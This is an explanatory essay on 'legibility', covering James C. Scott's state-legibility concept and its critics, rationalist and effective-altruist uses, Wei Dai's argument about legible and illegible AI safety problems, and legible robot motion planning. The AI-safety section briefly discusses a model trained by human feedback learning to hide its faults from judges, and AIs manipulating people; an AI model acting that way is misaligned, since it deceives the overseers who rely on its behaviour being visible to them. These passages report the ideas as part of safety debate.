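# Legibility: James C. Scott's term, legible robot motion, and the word's uses in AI alignment

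## Scott's concept: how states make societies readable, and what they lose

In everyday English, legibility is how easily someone can read a piece of writing. Political science and robotics have each made it a technical term. In political science, the term goes back to James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott (1936–2024), a political scientist and anthropologist at Yale, used it for the way governments arrange a society in standard, countable forms so that officials at the centre can see and manage it. In robotics, it goes back to 2013, when Anca Dragan and colleagues called a robot's motion legible if a person watching could tell early what the robot was reaching for. Writers on artificial intelligence have since borrowed from both fields.

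Uses of the word "legibility" differ in what is read, who reads it, and who changes to make the reading possible. In Scott's sense, state legibility, an official who lives elsewhere reads a population and its land, and the population does most of the changing, often under compulsion. In Dragan's sense, a person reads a robot's movement, and the robot adjusts the movement to suit the person.

### The forest

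Scott's first case is German forestry in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. An old forest held trees of many species and ages, along with underbrush, animals, rotting wood and whatever the local villagers gathered there. The treasury cared only about how much timber it could sell each year. Foresters first estimated that quantity for the existing forests, then replanted so that the forests would resemble the estimate. They planted large stands of Norway spruce or Scots pine, uniform in species and age, and cleared the underbrush so that lumberjacks could move about. An official could now work out the value of such a forest from an office. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, a review of Scott's book by the economist J. Bradford DeLong (1999), says that forest owners grew richer for the first century or so.

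The damage came from losing things that the timber tables left out. With the underbrush gone, there were fewer kinds of insects, birds and mammals. Without the animals and the rotting wood, the soil regained fewer nutrients. Trees of equal age knocked each other over in storms, and pests that fed on spruce had plenty to eat. Scott calls the outcome *Waldsterben*, or forest death.

Forest science supports a milder version of this story about timber yields. Julian Evans (2000), in *Sustainability of Productivity in Successive Rotations*, reviewed the evidence on growing successive tree crops on the same land. The German evidence of decline dates from the 1920s, when a study of spruce in Saxony found that second and third crops had dropped two quality classes (grades of how well a stand grows) in 8 percent of plantations. Evans attributes this mainly to planting spruce on unsuitable sites. He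 warns that researchers tended to measure where trees were already doing badly, so the older figures may overrepresent places with poor growth. Later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem, according to *Evidence of productivity changes*, a version of the review from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. By the 1990s, young stands of pure spruce in Saxony were outgrowing their equivalents of 50 or 100 years before. *Tree growth on the fast track* reports that spruce and beech stands on German experimental plots, which foresters have monitored since 1870, have added volume 10 to 30 percent faster since 1960.

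The faster growth in Europe does not fully vindicate the old foresters. Evans attributes it partly to extra carbon dioxide and to nitrogen in the rain, and partly to the end of harmful habits such as raking up the litter on the forest floor. Elsewhere, yields collapsed where managers destroyed that layer. Pine yields in South Australia fell by an average of 30 percent in the second crop, and by 1990 researchers had traced the loss to weeds and to harvesting and site preparation methods that wasted organic matter. So Scott seems right that something nobody had counted mattered. But the decline was avoidable, and in Australia researchers found the remedy. After managers changed their methods and planted better stock, later crops outgrew the first.

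Scott's point about fragility has held up somewhat better. Germany's spruce stocks fell by 17 percent between 2012 and 2022, and Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025) links the loss to climate change. But the lesson about monoculture is unclear, because stocks of pine, which covers slightly more ground than spruce, rose over the same period.

### Names, maps and measures

States standardized names, land records and measures much as the foresters standardized forests. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), Scott compares local ways of naming with official ones. Both identify a person or place precisely, but for different readers. Villagers can tell two Johns apart by trade or by father. A tax collector from the capital needs a surname that stays the same from one register to the next and passes from parent to child. Land maps assigned each plot to an owner who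 owed tax on it, whereas by custom several households might share its use. Standard weights and measures replaced local ones that an outsider could not compare.

Such maps mislead planners who forget how much the maps omit. DeLong repeats Scott's example of the first railway from Paris to Strasbourg. The official Victor Legrand drew it as a straight line across the plateau of Brie, far from the populated Marne, and it was ruinously expensive.

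Categories can also change the people they describe. Scott gives an example in a reply to critics in Cato Unbound (2010). When the Dutch came to Batavia, on Java, they labelled one group "the Chinese", though its members did not use that name and their customs blended into those of their neighbours. The Dutch gave the group its own quarter, courts, schools and headmen, and after some 60 years the category had become an identity that people lived by.

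### Mētis, and the conditions for disaster

Scott uses the Greek word mētis for the knowledge that officials miss, which is practical, learned by experience, and hard to write down as rules. His example in *Seeing Like a State* is riding a bicycle. Nobody could ride at the first attempt from written instructions, however good, because the skill consists of small corrections that a rider learns by making them. Scott claims more broadly that every formal order is "parasitic on informal processes", meaning that a written plan works only because people on the spot keep doing things it does not mention.

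Between 1973 and 1976, Julius Nyerere's government in Tanzania moved some five million farmers and their families into new villages, where the state could provide schools, clinics and clean water, and also collect taxes. Planners put many houses near all-weather roads, on land that was unfamiliar or wrong for the crops. Farmers lived too far from their fields to guard them against pests. Crowding people and livestock together encouraged cholera and animal epidemics, and herders could not keep cattle in one place without ruining the grazing land. Farmers who had worked the old land knew most of this, but the planners did not use their knowledge. Scott thinks the scheme did less harm than it might have because peasants fled, smuggled, traded unofficially and dragged their feet.

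In Scott's account a full-scale disaster takes four things together:

- the administrative ordering of nature and society, which is to say legibility;
- high modernism, a very strong confidence that experts can redesign society from above on scientific lines;
- an authoritarian state that is able and willing to force the design through;
- a civil society too weak to resist.

Only the first of these is legibility, and every modern state practises it. In his Cato Unbound reply, Scott insisted that legibility is a capacity whose moral worth depends on how it is used. When a standard French citizenship replaced the medieval estates, people gained equal rights but could also be conscripted into Napoleon's armies. Scott did not defend all local practices either, since they can be oppressive too.

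Two of the four conditions concern raw political power, which raises the question of how much legibility explains. In *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), Daniel Little, a philosopher of social science, reads the book as fundamentally opposed to authoritarianism, not to science or modernity as such. That is fair, but authoritarian rule alone would not explain the kind of damage. Nyerere wanted the villages to prosper, but they failed at crop-watching, soils and grazing, which a planner could not see on a map. Soviet collectivization, where high estimates put the deaths at around 10 million, fits in another way, because the collective farms were legible for the state's purposes. Scott notes that they may have failed badly as farms while serving the state well as a means of seizing grain and controlling the countryside.

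### Hayek's argument, and the choice of cases

DeLong admired the book but thought that economists had heard most of it before. The Austrian economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek had argued before the Second World War that central planning must fail because the knowledge it needs is scattered among people on the spot. This is very close to what Scott says about mētis. Yet DeLong found no mention of Mises in the index and only six of Hayek, several of them passing or hostile. He suspected that Scott feared being taken for a free-market libertarian. DeLong, who calls himself a liberal Keynesian and a social democrat, saw no such danger because one can accept the case against central planning and still support the welfare state.

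Scott had a reason for keeping his distance from Hayek. The book's introduction says that its conclusions apply to standardization by markets as much as by bureaucrats. *Scott versus Hayek* (Farrell 2010) quotes an interview that gives the example of the Chicago grain trade, where a great natural variety of corn, soya and wheat had to fit into two or three grades before anyone could ship it in bulk. DeLong called the parallel between markets and bureaucrats "undemonstrated". Shoppers buy the tasteless tomatoes that growers developed for machine picking for their low price, and a firm that ignores its workers' skill tends to lose business to one that uses it.

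Replying eleven years later, Scott conceded that market standardization might bring massive gains, but asked how much coercion it involves. He argued that language becomes standard with very little coercion, while officially assigned ethnicity requires a great deal. Markets become more coercive, he said, when large firms use their wealth to buy favourable laws, because the weaker party can no longer really refuse. This is a reasonable point about power, but it leaves most of DeLong's objection about knowledge unanswered, because grain grades and dull tomatoes are far less harmful than what happened in Tanzania. *Markets and Metis*, an article that reads Hayek and Scott together, finds the same division. Hayek concludes from the loss of local knowledge that prices are indispensable, while Scott counts capitalist markets among the things that simplify perversely.

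DeLong also asked why Scott begins with a forest that failed, when English farmers a century or so earlier had experimented systematically with crop rotation and nutrients and learned how to get high yields that lasted. Because the whole book is about famous failures, it cannot be used to estimate how often legibility projects fail. The early spruce studies had the same limitation, since they looked where trees were sick. Most countries now have surnames, land registers and metric units without having suffered anything like collectivization. Scott's four conditions allow for that, but he drew them from the failures too. Testing them would require finding governments that met all four and seeing how many of their schemes worked.

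Detailed cases can show how a failure came about. In *Scott's social imagination* (2010), Little finds Scott's detail so fine-grained that it "leaves little to doubt". That may be true of the mechanism in Tanzania or Brasília, but it does not extend to the general claim.

### What legibility makes possible

Political scientists and economists have since measured legibility and asked what states do with it. In 2017, Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang proposed a measure based on the ages recorded in censuses. People who do not know their exact age, or do not care to tell an official, tend to give a figure ending in 0 or 5. The more the recorded ages cluster on those digits, the less the state knows about its population. Lee and Zhang computed this for national censuses around the world since 1960. According to *Count me if you can*, an essay on Imperial Russia, they found that states with more accurate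 ages collected taxes more effectively and provided more public goods. However, rounding also reflects poor schooling, and a correlation cannot show whether legibility came before effective taxation and public goods or after them. *No taxation without informational foundation* (vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about revenue, using cross-country statistics and the histories of Argentina and Chile.

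Experiments give stronger evidence of cause and effect. In Liberia, the tax roll held only an estimated 5 to 10 percent of properties, according to IGC's *Increasing property tax compliance in Liberia*. For *Becoming Legible to the State* (2025), the economist Oyebola Okunogbe used a new digital property database there to vary the tax notices that owners received. Notices with the owner's name and a photograph of the property raised the share of owners who paid from 2 percent to over 8 percent, but only if the notices also stated the penalties for not paying. The effect lasted into the fourth year, and the programme covered its cost within one year. As in Scott's account of disasters, though on a smaller scale, being visible to the state changed little until the state also showed that it could act.

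Jonathan Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied a large Congolese city whose government sent tax collectors to a random selection of its 356 neighbourhoods. The state had never before registered most residents or asked them for a formal tax. Compliance rose from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods also became about 5 percentage points more likely to participate politically, by attending town hall meetings or submitting evaluations of the government. The study cannot separate the effect of registration from that of the demand for money. Still, it complicates Scott's view that a weak civil society is one of the conditions for disaster, because a state's first effort to make its citizens legible made them more politically active.

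Legibility may also reinforce itself. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024) argues that rulers who cannot observe a region's economy leave it to local elites and have little reason to pay for censuses there. Once they can observe it, they send their own agents, and better records become worth the expense. The paper tests this in colonial Mexico, where a new way of refining silver made output easier for the Spanish crown to track. But *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that beyond some threshold, further visibility erodes the consent and trust on which a state's capacity rests. Weigel's Congolese city, where the government had barely begun to keep a register, was presumably far below that threshold.

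## How rationalist writers adopted the word, and Wei Dai's illegible safety problems

Bloggers carried Scott's idea out of political science and changed its meaning along the way. Venkatesh Rao, in *A Big Little Idea Called Legibility* (2010), an essay on the blog Ribbonfarm, turned the history into a general recipe for failure:

1. Look at something complicated, such as the social life of an old city.
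2. Fail to grasp how it works.
3. Put this down to the thing being irrational, and not to your own limits.
4. Imagine a clean, idealized replacement.
5. Argue that the replacement is rational because it is simple and orderly.
6. Impose it by force, knocking down the old version if need be.
7. Watch it fail.

Rao traces the trouble to the third step, in which someone who finds a thing confusing concludes that it makes no sense. In Scott's account, the disasters also required an authoritarian state and a weak civil society. Rao thinks anyone can make the mistake, and he sees it in companies and in people who run their lives by twelve-step formulas. He suspects that legibility tempts people because it calms the anxiety they feel at apparent chaos. This broader claim has less support than Scott's history. Rao proposed the fall of Rome as a large-scale example while still partway through Gibbon's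 *Decline and Fall*. He acknowledged that such schemes can succeed, since railways and airlines could not have run on the different local times that towns kept in the eighteenth century.

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2017) of *Seeing Like a State* brought the argument to the rationalists, a community around the website LessWrong whose members try to improve their own reasoning and worry a lot about AI. Alexander, a psychiatrist, most readily accepted the part that matched his work. Patients know their own illnesses much as farmers know their own plots. Some become agitated on sedatives, or more anxious when they do exercises meant to reduce anxiety, and they will usually tell a doctor who asks. Some doctors refuse to prescribe until a patient gives up marijuana, and are then surprised when the patient gets much worse without it.

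But Alexander admitted that he found this convincing because he already believed it. He could not find a rule in the book for telling in advance when ordinary people know more than experts, as Tanzanian farmers did compared with colonial agronomists, and when they don't, as with people who refuse vaccines for fear of autism against doctors' advice. Japan's Meiji Restoration changed everything at once and was a great success. Alexander also thought Scott had conceded so much that it was hard to see what remained of the case. Scott granted that the crowded old cities had no sewers and life expectancies in the forties, and that scientific farming multiplied yields. Alexander noticed a gap in the idea of mētis too. A farmer can learn by trial and error how to work a field, but it does not follow that a whole society will converge on good customs.

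Scott often used "rationalism" for the excesses of high modernism, and Alexander thought the resemblance to his own community went beyond the word. Rationalists hope that general reasoning skills will carry over to any subject. Alexander doubted that they would in practical matters where people have built up mētis over centuries, so he was wary of rationalist self-help. He was more hopeful about the study of existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival, because it had no traditional practice for rationalists to damage. That is a fair point, but it also means rationalists have no tested practice to fall back on when their theories are wrong.

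### A relation between a thing and its reader

People usually came to the subject through Rao and Alexander. The LessWrong post *Legibility Notes on Man as a Rationalist Animal* recommends Rao for the shortest introduction and Alexander for concrete examples. In *Legibility as a relationship* (2020), David MacIver also pointed newcomers to Rao, but admitted to using the concept "wrong" and argued that his usage was better. For MacIver, a thing is legible to the extent that a particular reader can understand it with little work, so it makes no sense to call something legible without asking to whom. He compared this to attractiveness, since people are attractive to someone in particular, even if tastes overlap.

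His example is weights and measures. No village's measures were less legible than another's. The trouble began when people with different measures had to deal with each other and someone had to convert. Two merchants who trade often will settle on a common measure without anyone forcing them. A government deals with so many merchants that converting would be nearly impossible, and it has the power to impose its own standard, so the merchants adapt. MacIver thinks marginalised people have to make themselves legible to the mainstream for the same reason.

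MacIver objects that the original concept treats legibility as a property of the system. This is slightly unfair to Scott, whose villagers and tax collectors each had their own way of telling two Johns apart. The objection applies better to Rao's recipe, in which a complex reality is confusing almost regardless of who is looking at it.

MacIver's definition also allows for legibility without simplification or control, since a reader may come to understand something that has not changed. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, tend to use the word in this looser way. In a discussion called *The way EA uses legible is not very legible*, one commenter said that Scott meant making society simpler and more uniform, mainly to control it, while effective altruists meant ease of understanding in general.

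### Legibility as a virtue of arguments

In 2022 Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who spot-checks the claims of nonfiction books on a blog, applied Scott's word to arguments and treated legibility as desirable. Epistemic legibility is how easily a reader can check the reasoning and evidence behind a claim. Suppose a writer gives a figure for English GDP in 1700, names the method used to derive it from tax records and cites a source for the records. That claim is very legible, even though Van Nostrand made up the figure by typing at random. "Historically, England was rich" is not legible, because it gives a reader nothing to check. "Historically, England was richer than France" is somewhere in between.

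A legible claim can still be wrong, but its legibility lets a critic show where. A critic of a vague argument has to imagine and answer every reason the writer might have had. Most critics give up, so vague writers face fewer objections than careful ones. Scott helped inspire the idea. Van Nostrand remembered Scott's later book *Against the Grain*, on the earliest states, as unusually easy to check, but found on returning to it that the first three chapters never define "state".

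Legible writing takes extra work from the writer and gives any reader the means to object. In Scott's cases, by contrast, legibility gave officials power over peasants, who had reason to stay hard to read. Van Nostrand knew that people who borrow Scott's word usually mean it as a criticism, and chose it partly as a reminder of legibility's drawbacks.

Jan Kulveit, in *Limits to Legibility* (2022), thought those costs were larger than they looked. He compared human judgement to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. One part of AlphaGo searches through possible continuations, and anyone can follow a sequence of board positions. Another part, a neural network, estimates how promising a position is. Its estimate depends on a huge number of past games, and nobody can readily trace it to particular ones. Kulveit thinks mastery of a field often consists of something like this network.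 This is close to Scott's mētis, except that the knowledge belongs to one expert rather than a village.

Demanding reasons from such an expert can backfire. Engineers could easily make AlphaGo display a few continuations that agree with the network's evaluation. A viewer might find them convincing and still not know why the program chose the move. According to Kulveit, people do much the same when they reach a conclusion by intuition and then produce a presentable argument for it. They may then abandon a sound conclusion because someone refuted the argument. A Go master who played only the moves that were easiest to justify would become a weaker player.

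Kulveit would rather people describe where an intuition comes from. Someone might feel, for example, that a friend should not adopt a certain productivity system. Citing a weak study from Twitter would misrepresent their reason. It would be better to say that the feeling is hard to explain, but that it draws on about a hundred people they met on courses and that similar feelings have been right more than half the time. A listener can weigh that record, even though it is not impressive. Kulveit also agrees that society would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning, so he and Van Nostrand disagree less than it first appears.

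AlphaGo earned trust by winning games, but nobody in AI safety has a record like that to cite. Kulveit says disagreements between leading figures such as Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky often come down to taste. A newcomer is like a Go novice who watches two grandmasters dispute a position and can't make them play it out. Kulveit warns the novice not to be swayed by a few hand-picked arguments, but this doesn't help much in deciding which grandmaster to believe.

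### Wei Dai's argument

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography and a long-standing writer on AI safety, applied the word to the dangers of AI in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai's version concerns legibility to company leaders and policymakers, because they decide whether a powerful AI goes into use.

Dai assumes that these leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or to let others deploy one, while safety problems they understand look unsolved. Solving such a problem therefore removes a reason to wait and brings deployment forward. Leaders will probably deploy despite other problems that are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so earlier deployment leaves less time to solve those.

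Dai concludes that, for people concerned with human survival, working on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, much like working to make AI more capable. Working directly on an obscure problem is better, but while hardly anyone sees the problem, researchers are unlikely to solve it and get companies to adopt the solution. Dai therefore ranks making obscure problems legible above both. Doing so would be almost as good as solving them, since leaders who understood the problems would hold back. Dai reached this view after wondering why it felt bad to hear that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining the AI company Anthropic to work on alignment, when Dai had long wanted more philosophers in the field.

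Scott sided with the people whose knowledge central decision-makers ignored, and he valued those people's ability to resist. Dai hopes to give decision-makers the knowledge they lack in a form they can use.

Readers of the post asked for examples. Dai found legible problems easy to name, such as a model that expresses a desire to cause human extinction or helps terrorists build biological weapons on demand, which most AI companies would hold back. Illegible problems were harder to illustrate, because most readers would fail to understand a true example or would dismiss it. Five days later Dai published a list anyway, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). Many of the entries are philosophical, such as decision theory, metaethics (what moral claims are and whether they can be true) and metaphilosophy (what philosophical reasoning is and how it works). Other entries warn that AI might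 give someone power over space colonies or vast virtual worlds, which might corrupt that person's values, or that AIs might manipulate people, whether or not anyone intends it. The list also includes strategic problems, such as how a developer could win an AI race while holding itself to strict safety standards.

Some of these problems could take a very long time to solve. In a separate note, Dai argues that protecting the welfare of AI systems may depend on understanding consciousness, and that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take decades.

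LessWrong writers were still linking to the argument in May 2026, and the research organisation Forethought discussed illegible problems, among other topics, in a podcast interview with Dai.

### Whether leaders wait

Many commenters doubted that leaders hold back because of problems they understand. One called this premise "the halt assumption" and gave as a counterexample the Pentagon's announcement of a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI, about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Others expected competition to push companies to deploy even a system with a clearly demonstrated chance of catastrophe.

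Dai answered one version of this objection by replacing "legible" with "actually likely to gate deployment". The argument then holds for any problems that fit that description, but there may be few of them. The change also weakens Dai's claim that explaining an obscure problem to leaders is nearly as good as solving it. That is true only if the leaders then delay deployment, and leaders who ignore problems that are already obvious may well ignore the next one.

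A commenter on the follow-up list had given up on making decision-makers understand things they don't profit from understanding. The commenter argued that if the head of an AI company became worried enough to slow down, investors would press for speed or find a replacement, and rivals would overtake the company anyway. Another commenter replied that the heads of the main companies would gladly accept a solution to the loss of control over AI, because they would die too. That seems right, but it does not cover much of Dai's list. For example, a leader whom AI makes very powerful may not see the corrupting effect of power as a problem. Dai was unsure how much of the trouble comes from conflicting interests and how much from honest mistakes, but reported focusing more on the mistakes in practice.

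### What work on legible problems does

Even if leaders do delay deployment over some problems, solving a particular legible one may not bring deployment forward. One commenter gave the example of Carlsmith's new job, which involved the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave. The commenter argued that Anthropic would not delay a model because that document was mediocre, so without Carlsmith the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

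The same commenter pointed out that Dai compares problems as if they were equally easy to work on. Safety work may be most valuable shortly before AIs become dangerous, when researchers can reproduce the problems in experiments. Those experiments would make the problems both legible and easier to solve. This is a serious objection to Dai's advice, because researchers who followed it would move on just as their work became productive. The objection is weaker for metaethics, where nobody expects experiments to settle much.

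In a footnote, Dai restates an older argument of Christiano's that solving a legible problem is sometimes a prerequisite for solving an obscure one. Aligning AI systems far more capable than today's may first require learning to align current ones. That would justify work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Dai questions how strong the dependency is, and asks whether other, less legible problems would still be safer and more valuable to work on. The second question is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Christiano's argument, because someone still has to do the legible work if the dependency holds.

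John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agreed with Dai about what to avoid, but he was not much worried that progress on legible problems would speed up deployment. He objected instead that people often solve legible problems in ways that make the illegible ones worse, with RLHF as the central example. A model trained to please its human judges might, for instance, learn to hide the faults they would object to. If Wentworth is right, legible work can do harm even when leaders pay no attention to safety, so his argument does not need the halt assumption.

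Wentworth also distrusted the form of Dai's argument, which is that people should not do something good because others will respond badly. Dai replied that the case against making AI more capable has the same form. A more capable AI does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it, and the people who build such systems also say they are making something good. Wentworth thought capabilities work was more directly dangerous. The parallel is fair, but it will persuade only readers who already think capabilities work is harmful.

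Dai also says in the post that legibility is a matter of degree, and uses two classes only to keep the explanation simple. This simplification matters for one piece of advice in the discussion, that researchers should move on once a problem becomes legible because further progress might then do harm. A commenter objected that working on a half-understood problem is probably a good way to make it better understood. If so, solving a problem and explaining it may be the same activity for a long time.

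### Whether obscure problems matter

The commenter who named the halt assumption also suggested that problems may be obscure because they are unimportant. The longer people discuss a problem without clearly describing how it would lead to catastrophe, the commenter argued, the likelier it is that it never would. Many of the philosophical questions could also wait until after a very capable AI arrives, provided that people could still correct it. Dai replied by pointing to a worry on the list called "morality is scary", which is that human morality often grows out of status games that amplify arbitrary values, with frightening results. Being able to correct an AI helps little if the people correcting it have bad values and no good way of finding out.

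Van Nostrand's distinction is useful here. To an outsider, a real problem that nobody has managed to explain looks the same as a confusion, and Dai's confidence does not help tell them apart, any more than a grandmaster's does. Trying to make the problem legible is at least a test, because either a clear account of the danger emerges or, after enough failed attempts, people have some reason to stop looking.

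Dai has another reason for wanting leaders to understand more than one danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superhuman AI, concentrates on the risk that a misaligned AI takes over. If someone found a convincing way to align AI, the public would see no reason left to hold back, even though the other problems on Dai's list would remain. But the list is long, and Dai felt some hopelessness about explaining all of it to the people who matter. Dai also admitted to having had little reach beyond LessWrong.

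The list ends with a less demanding plan that came from a discussion with the commenter Will Petillo. Leaders could learn that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see, and that it is therefore risky to deploy an AI just because the visible problems look solved. The sceptical commenter thought the best way to persuade them would be to show them at least one problem that once seemed esoteric but now has a clear and compelling account of how it could lead to catastrophe. Dai believes that some problems on the list have become more legible over the years. The commenter, after what they admitted was a quick skim, could not think of many that had.

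## Legible and predictable behaviour in robots and planning agents

Wei Dai wanted company leaders to understand dangers that hardly anyone can explain. Roboticists took on a much smaller task, such as making it clear which of two bottles a robot's hand is reaching for. This was small enough for them to define legibility mathematically and test the definition on hundreds of people.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of robot motion by the direction of the observer's inference. Motion is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the goal from it, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. The paper challenged the common assumption in robotics that predictable motion is also legible.

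In robotics, the word "legibility" comes from handwriting, not from Scott. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, a journal paper that extends the earlier work, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) note that people write neatly when someone else has to read the result but scrawl out of habit in a diary. A friend who opened the diary would expect the usual scrawl, so neat writing there would be legible but unpredictable.

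Motion is both legible and predictable when only one goal could explain it. When two objects stand close together, a motion can have one property without the other. Reaching straight for the right-hand of two bottles is predictable, but for the first part of the reach, the hand could just as well be going for the left-hand one. Swinging the hand out to the right is more legible because it shows the goal early, though people wouldn't expect that path.

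### The observer's inference

The model assumes that people expect a robot to be efficient. A cost C, such as path length, measures inefficiency, and the most predictable path is the one with the lowest C. A slightly longer path would not greatly surprise anyone, so paths with higher C are still possible, but their probability falls exponentially as C increases.

An observer who does not know the goal has to reason backwards from the movement. Suppose the robot started at S and has reached Q. For each candidate goal G, Bayes' rule gives

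P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C[path so far] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

P(G) is how likely goal G seemed before the robot moved, and V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G. The fraction compares the best route to G that includes the path so far with the best route from the start. The probabilities of all the goals must add up to 1. The formula is an approximation because it uses only the lowest-cost path in each case, while an exact calculation would include every possible path to each goal.

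Suppose the cost is path length and the robot starts at (0,0). Its true goal is at (3,4) and the other candidate is at (−3,4). Both are 5 units away and seem equally likely at first. If the robot moves one unit straight toward its goal, it is 4 units from that goal and 4.82 from the other, and the model gives the true goal a probability of 0.69. If the robot's first move is one unit sideways to (1,0), it is 4.47 units from its goal and 5.66 from the other, and the probability is 0.77 instead. The sideways move makes the total path to the goal 5.47 units long rather than 5.

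A path's legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on early moments:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

One choice of weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. The planner starts from the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the legibility score. The path bends away from the wrong object, and it bends further when the objects are closer together. This exaggeration, which is also one of the Disney animators' twelve principles, results from raising the score and was not programmed in separately. With three objects in a row, the most legible way to reach the middle one is to go straight, because a swerve would suggest one of the others.

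### What observers made of it

For their first experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants watched slowed-down videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human reaching for one of two objects. The researchers cropped out the human's head so that participants couldn't use the eyes to guess the target. Each of the three reached either directly or along a path that curved away from the other object.

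Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Wrong answers scored zero, and right answers scored more the earlier they were given. Participants averaged 6.75 for the curved paths and 5.73 for the direct ones, compared with an expected 2.5 for random guessing. This supports the model, but the effect is small, as the choice of path accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in scores.

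Other participants knew the goal, drew the path they expected, and rated how well the video matched it. The dot's direct path matched better than its curved one. The paper reports the same result for the human, but gives a p-value of 0.28, which is probably a misprint. HERB's direct path was no more predictable than its curved one. The researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, and each gave a different answer. One thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object unless it came from the side. Another expected the robot to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would brace itself against the other object.

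So the weak point is the cost function. A planner can only match expectations that it models correctly, and people had no common expectation of how an unfamiliar machine would move. This supports David MacIver's view that nothing is legible without a particular reader. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning the cost function from each person's demonstrations. They also tried showing people the robot's movements to teach them what to expect, which helped with fairly natural motion but much less with stranger kinds. This second approach relies on people adapting, as the schemes of Scott's officials did, but without compulsion.

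### The trust region

The same example shows a flaw in the formula, which never penalizes wasted movement. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. If the robot wanders ten units sideways, to (10,0), its whole journey becomes 18 units long instead of 5. The model gives the true goal a probability of 0.996, whereas a person would more likely conclude that the robot had broken down.

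In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) deal with this by having the planner search for the most legible path among those whose cost C is no greater than a limit β. They call this set of paths a trust region because the model of the observer can be trusted only inside it.

The second experiment in the journal paper tested the idea with the moving dot and seven values of the limit, from no exaggeration up to 320. Across the 297 usable responses, legibility rose at first, reached its highest average at 40, and then levelled off. Even at 320 the score was not significantly lower, although the researchers had expected a fall. People watching the extreme path either answered almost at once or waited until the end, which suggested that the middle of the movement confused them.

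A follow-up with 90 people therefore showed only the first half of the path. Their confidence, counted as negative when they guessed wrong, was higher at a limit of 40 than at either extreme. At 320 they were also much more likely to think that the robot was heading for neither object. This is the best evidence for the trust region, although the robot was only a dot on a screen, and a designer would have to find the right limit again for each robot and setting.

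In Dragan's 2015 thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, people worked beside a physical robot. Legible motion made the collaboration more effective and fluent than predictable motion, which did better than motion planned only to reach the goal and avoid collisions. The improvement from predictable to legible motion was the smaller of the two, so much of the benefit came from taking the observer into account at all.

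Exaggerating a motion in a fixed way can also make it less legible. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, asked 14 people to show by movement alone which of two bottles they were reaching for. They slowed down, opened their hands earlier and often changed their grip, but they hardly exaggerated. (In the pilot, two people who already knew the research did exaggerate, much as Dragan's robots do.) The researchers then tested all four cues, including exaggeration, on a simulated robot and asked 30 people to guess its target. Exaggeration alone made their guesses worse. It helped only when combined with a change of grip, and all four cues together worked best. The result does not refute Dragan's model, because the videos gave little sense of depth and the robot's path always bulged to one side instead of being optimized. But it shows that a swerve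 that looks informative from above may mislead someone sitting across the table.

### Plans instead of paths

Task planning deals with sequences of actions, such as those needed to fetch coffee or tidy a room. The most efficient plan can be one that no person would think of. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) give the example of a robot told to darken a bright room. It could close the blinds or switch off the lights, but if moving around is difficult, its most efficient option may be to break the bulbs. They had the robot weigh a plan's efficiency against its distance from the plan a human would expect. Nobody can observe that expectation directly, so they trained a model on people's descriptions of what each action seemed to be for.

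Other groups used overlapping words for related ideas, and Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, tried to sort them out. They illustrated three terms with a robot that moves across a grid of squares and cannot go backwards:

- **Explicability** is how close a plan comes to what the observer expects, given a known goal. Going straight to the goal is explicable. A detour is not, even if the robot takes it because its arm might hit a wall, when the observer doesn't know about the arm.
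- **Predictability** means fewer possible plans, given a known goal. After the first step of a predictable plan, only one way of finishing remains.
- **Legibility** means fewer possible goals. The grid has three, and the first step of a legible plan already shows which one the robot is heading for.

An explicable plan can be unpredictable if several routes are equally short, because the observer cannot tell which one the robot will take. A plan can also be predictable but inexplicable, as when a robot begins with a strange move that leaves it only one way to finish. The observer then knows what comes next but not why the robot began that way.

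Dragan's "predictable" motion matches what an observer would expect given the goal, so it is close to what planning researchers call explicable. Yet Chakraborti and colleagues list the 2013 paper under predictability, and Zhang and colleagues had compared Dragan's legibility to their own predictability. Part of the confusion probably arises because open space has a single shortest path to a goal, so the path people expect is also the only one they consider likely. On a grid, many routes tie for shortest, so a route can match people's expectations without being the only likely one.

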